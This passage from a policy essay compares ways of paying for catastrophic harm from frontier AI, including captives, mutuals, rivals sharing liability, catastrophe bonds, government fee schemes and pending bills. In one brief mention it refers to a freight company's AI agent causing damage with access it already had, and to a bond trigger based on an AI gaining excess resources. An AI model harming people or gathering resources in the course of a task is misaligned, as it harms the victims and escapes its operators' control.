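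A requirement to buy insurance would achieve little if developers could insure themselves. Google and Microsoft already use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored the idea. A captive that passes none of the risk to outsiders is much like a coal company's self-bond, because the money to keep the promise still comes from the same corporate group. In a later version of the proposal, Trout would ban pure captives and encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers.

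Members of a mutual have a reason to inspect one another, and no single member controls it. If developers wouldn't form one, Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, suggests that the government could require insurers to cover them through a joint company. But a mutual would start with almost no money. If six developers each paid in $1 billion a year, it would have $6 billion after one year and $30 billion after five, provided it paid no claims. To cover a large accident sooner, it would need the right to collect more from its members after the accident, which the nuclear scheme has.

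### Making rivals pay the rest

Under Friedman's proposal, if one frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for it, the others would have to cover the shortfall, with riskier companies paying larger shares. This would give every developer a financial stake in its competitors' safety. Nobody would need to set money aside in advance. The idea comes from state guaranty associations, which make insurance companies cover the claims of a member that fails.

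Suppose the developer with $200 billion causes the trillion-dollar accident, and five rivals split the remaining $800 billion equally. That developer leaves a 0.5 per cent risk of the accident each year, so its rivals together face an expected bill of $4 billion a year. Another $1.6 billion of safety spending would save the rivals $3.2 billion between them, but the developer wouldn't choose to spend it because it would get back only $0.8 billion. One rival would gain $0.64 billion, which is too little to cover the developer's $0.8 billion shortfall. Any two rivals could pay the developer to be more careful and still come out ahead.

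Companies would have to cooperate to make that deal, and antitrust law might discourage them. Friedman suggests an explicit exemption for genuine safety agreements.

Friedman argues that rivals should owe nothing until the company that caused the harm has exhausted its own money. This is Friedman's main answer to the worry that developers would take more risks if their rivals had to pay for the consequences. In the example, the company that caused the harm still loses all $200 billion, so it has at least as much reason to be careful as before. Friedman adds that any remaining recklessness would give rivals more reason to watch one another. At present, the victims bear the losses from that recklessness and have no way to monitor developers.

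This answer seems right as long as the company loses everything first. Friedman also considers letting rivals pay sooner, because the company might be best placed to prevent further harm, or a less careful competitor might buy its technology. The company's owners would then keep some of their investment, and the moral hazard would return. Friedman would reduce it by treating the rivals' payments as loans that the company had to repay.

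Measuring riskiness is another weak point. Friedman suggests a formula based on factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. These mostly measure how big a company is, so a developer couldn't reduce its share by testing its models more thoroughly. Trout makes the same complaint about the fees the American government once charged nuclear plants, which depended only on maximum power output.

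Friedman's rule also depends on a court first finding somebody liable. It would work best alongside a law like the Future of Life Institute's bill, which makes liability easier to prove but doesn't provide any extra money.

### Selling the risk to investors

A catastrophe bond lets investors take on part of a disaster risk in return for high interest. Insurers have long used such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes them for AI. A developer would set up a separate company to hold investors' money in safe assets, and would pay the investors every year. If a defined catastrophe occurred, the investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go towards claims even if the developer were bankrupt.

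AI Frontiers assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of their money in an average year, which is equivalent to losing everything once every 50 years. Because the risk is new and uncertain, they would demand that 2 per cent plus four to six times as much again:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year.

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could offer investors $50 million a year. That would support about $357 million of bonds at an annual rate of 14 per cent, or $500 million at 10 per cent. AI Frontiers gives the range as $350 million to $500 million and suggests the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. At the same rates, bonds of that size would cost developers between $300 million and $700 million a year.

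Developers would pay five to seven times what they could expect to get back from the bonds, and after seven to ten years without a payout they would have paid as much as the bonds could ever provide. A developer with billions in cash could put $500 million in a trust for victims at much lower cost. The main advantage of the bonds is that outsiders would judge the risk with their own money at stake. AI Frontiers would also add a surcharge based on an independent safety index, so that safer developers pay less.

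The trigger would be hard to write. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. A trigger based on a measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to more than a certain amount of resources, would pay out faster but might miss the harm that occurs. The freight company's agent, for example, did its damage with access it already had. A trigger based on losses across the whole industry would avoid arguments about which company was at fault, but it would make each developer worry less about its own mistakes.

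Trout and colleagues doubt that investors could price the bonds well, because developers know much more about their systems than investors do. They also note that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 per cent of cover in the cyber insurance market. AI Frontiers argues that even a failed sale would suggest that the danger is greater than developers or regulators had assumed. It might also mean that investors didn't understand what they were being offered.

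### A government guarantee that charges for risk

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered scheme like the one for nuclear power. Private insurance might pay roughly the first $500 million, and an industry pool would pay losses up to the low tens of billions, with the federal government as a backstop. The law would have to define in advance which events are covered. The drug company Merck spent years in court over whether an "act of war" exclusion applied to its claim of about $1.4 billion from a 2017 cyberattack. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts similar disputes over what counts as an "AI incident".

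A reactor accident happens at a known place, whereas a defect in a popular AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. CSIS therefore thinks an AI scheme would need new rules for when the government pays and how the companies involved share the layers of coverage that come before government payment.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes that developers pay the government a fee before each large training run, and that the government cover the disasters that might follow. An agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and experts, including the developers, would estimate in a survey how likely each one was.

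Developers have a reason to understate the danger, so the survey would pay people for giving answers that prove more common than the group predicted. If 30 per cent of experts put the chance of some disaster above one in a thousand, but the group had predicted that only 15 per cent would, those experts would earn a bonus. The method relies on people's tendency to think their own opinion is more widespread than others think it is. Someone who holds a view can therefore expect it to be more common than the group predicts, and earns the most by reporting it honestly.

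This works only if each expert expects most of the others to be honest. Trout would have independent experts greatly outnumber developers, and might ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. The government would fine people for colluding and reward those who reported it. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

The fees would help pay for safety research, and the government would contribute more to projects that several developers supported. Under the formula Trout favours, a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would end up with $16 million in total, while a project that received $4 million from one developer would get no extra money. This is meant to reward research that helps the whole industry, which no single company has enough reason to fund.

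Unlike compensation after the fact, a fee can deter developers from taking risks that would leave nobody alive to sue. At the earlier value of $1 million a life, the fee for a training run with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would be $8 billion. At one chance in 10,000, it would be $800 billion, which would amount to a ban. Thoughtful experts disagree about such risks by more than a factor of 100, so how the government combined their estimates would largely decide whether a company could train its model.

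### What lawmakers are considering

Three major proposals in Congress would let the government evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by 4 December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which would be a natural time to check the developer's financial security. California makes a similar check before it lets a company test self-driving cars.

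The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but victims would still need a developer that could pay. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a bond tied to the act would need some other condition, such as halting an agent on demand.

Illinois and New York require frontier developers to get outside audits, and Illinois also requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Audits and reports could help an insurer set premiums and a court decide whether a developer had broken the terms of a bond, but they don't compensate anyone.

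Some proposals would reduce what victims can collect. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers who volunteer for oversight by private bodies be protected from injury and damage claims when customers misuse their models. An Ohio bill would have courts presume that a developer wasn't liable for harms that a licensed private body had checked for. To overcome this presumption, a victim would need clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, or evidence that someone had misled the private body or concealed a serious risk from it.

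Such a certificate could prevent accidents if the inspectors were good. But it is close to the opposite of a guarantee, because victims bear more of the loss when the inspectors miss something. CSIS favours licensing these private bodies. The nonprofit Fathom, which developed the idea, sponsored the CSIS research, and Ball was a fellow there.

### How far the money would go

The table compares the main sources of money with losses of three sizes. It uses $20 billion for the industry pool, and its last row assumes that six developers could each pay $250 billion.

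| Source of money | Size | Share of a $1 billion loss | Share of a $100 billion loss | Share of a $10 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist AI policy | $50 million | 5% | 0.05% | 0.0005% |
| OpenAI's reported insurance | $300 million | 30% | 0.3% | 0.003% |
| First catastrophe bonds | $500 million | 50% | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| Catastrophe bonds after growth | $5 billion | All | 5% | 0.05% |
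| Industry pool | $20 billion | All | 20% | 0.2% |
| Insurance up to a cap like Trout's example | $200 billion | All | All | 2% |
| Anthropic's own money | $266 billion | All | All | 2.7% |
| Six developers sharing liability | $1.5 trillion | All | All | 15% |

The $200 billion policy doesn't exist. Trout thinks insurers would sell any one company at most a tenth of that coverage, so a mutual or the government would have to provide the rest.

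For a $100 billion loss, the amount victims recover depends more on the developer's own wealth than on any insurance it can buy today. Anthropic could pay in full, but a developer with $5 billion could pay only a small fraction unless its rivals or an industry pool had to contribute. For a $10 trillion loss, even the shared liability in the last row would leave $8.5 trillion unpaid, or about $25,000 for every person in the United States.

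The last row is also optimistic, since all six companies would probably be worth less after a catastrophe. Trout and colleagues warn that $100 billion of direct damage could lead to several trillion dollars in lost output across the wider economy if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew their cover. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, and some construction projects halted because their bank loans required that cover.

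### The case against bonding

Requiring large bonds could protect the biggest developers from competition. At catastrophe-bond prices, $20 billion of cover would cost between $2 billion and $2.8 billion a year. Anthropic could pay that with 3 or 4 per cent of its current revenue, but many startups earn less than that amount. Unlike the small oil companies that bonds drove out of Texas, a small AI developer may be just as careful as a large one, so bonds could drive out careful companies too.

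Supporters reply that only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, so a requirement limited to those companies would not apply to ordinary startups. Trout adds that large companies already have an advantage, because they can insure themselves through captives while smaller competitors go without cover or pay very high prices. A mutual might help the smaller frontier developers, since American antitrust law would not let it exclude them arbitrarily. This reply is fairly convincing for companies that already train frontier models, but less so for a newcomer that would have to provide the security before it had earned anything.

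Insurers might also get the price badly wrong. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover while asking little about their customers' security. The insurers' willingness to reimburse ransoms may even have helped finance more attacks. An AI insurer that behaved the same way would collect premiums without making anyone safer, and might fail when a large claim arrived.

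Trout answers with the history of nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report estimated once in 20,000. The insurers had very little data, but their estimate turned out to be much closer. Trout also argues that crude premiums are better than none. Even if a premium were based only on a company's size, the company would pay more as it ran more AI, though it would get no discount for careful testing.

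The nuclear record is encouraging, but reactors change slowly. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, new agents could handle tasks eight times as long a year after an insurer made its estimate. But an insurer can attack a copy of an AI model thousands of times to see how it fails, which nobody can do with a reactor. Frequent testing might therefore partly make up for the lack of a track record, provided developers gave insurers access to new models before release.

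Another objection is that putting a price on a dangerous activity can make it seem acceptable. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied Israeli day-care centres that began fining parents for collecting their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, apparently because parents felt they were now paying for the extra time. A developer that had bought catastrophe cover might similarly feel it had paid for the right to take the risk, and politicians might feel they had dealt with the problem.

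The fines were only a few dollars, though, and a premium of several billion dollars is much harder to ignore. Trout also presents insurance as an addition to safety regulation, so a regulator could still block a model whose developer had paid every premium. The objection is most serious when payment buys legal protection as well as insurance. Under a $200 billion cap, a developer that had paid its premium would owe nothing more even if its model did $10 trillion of damage.
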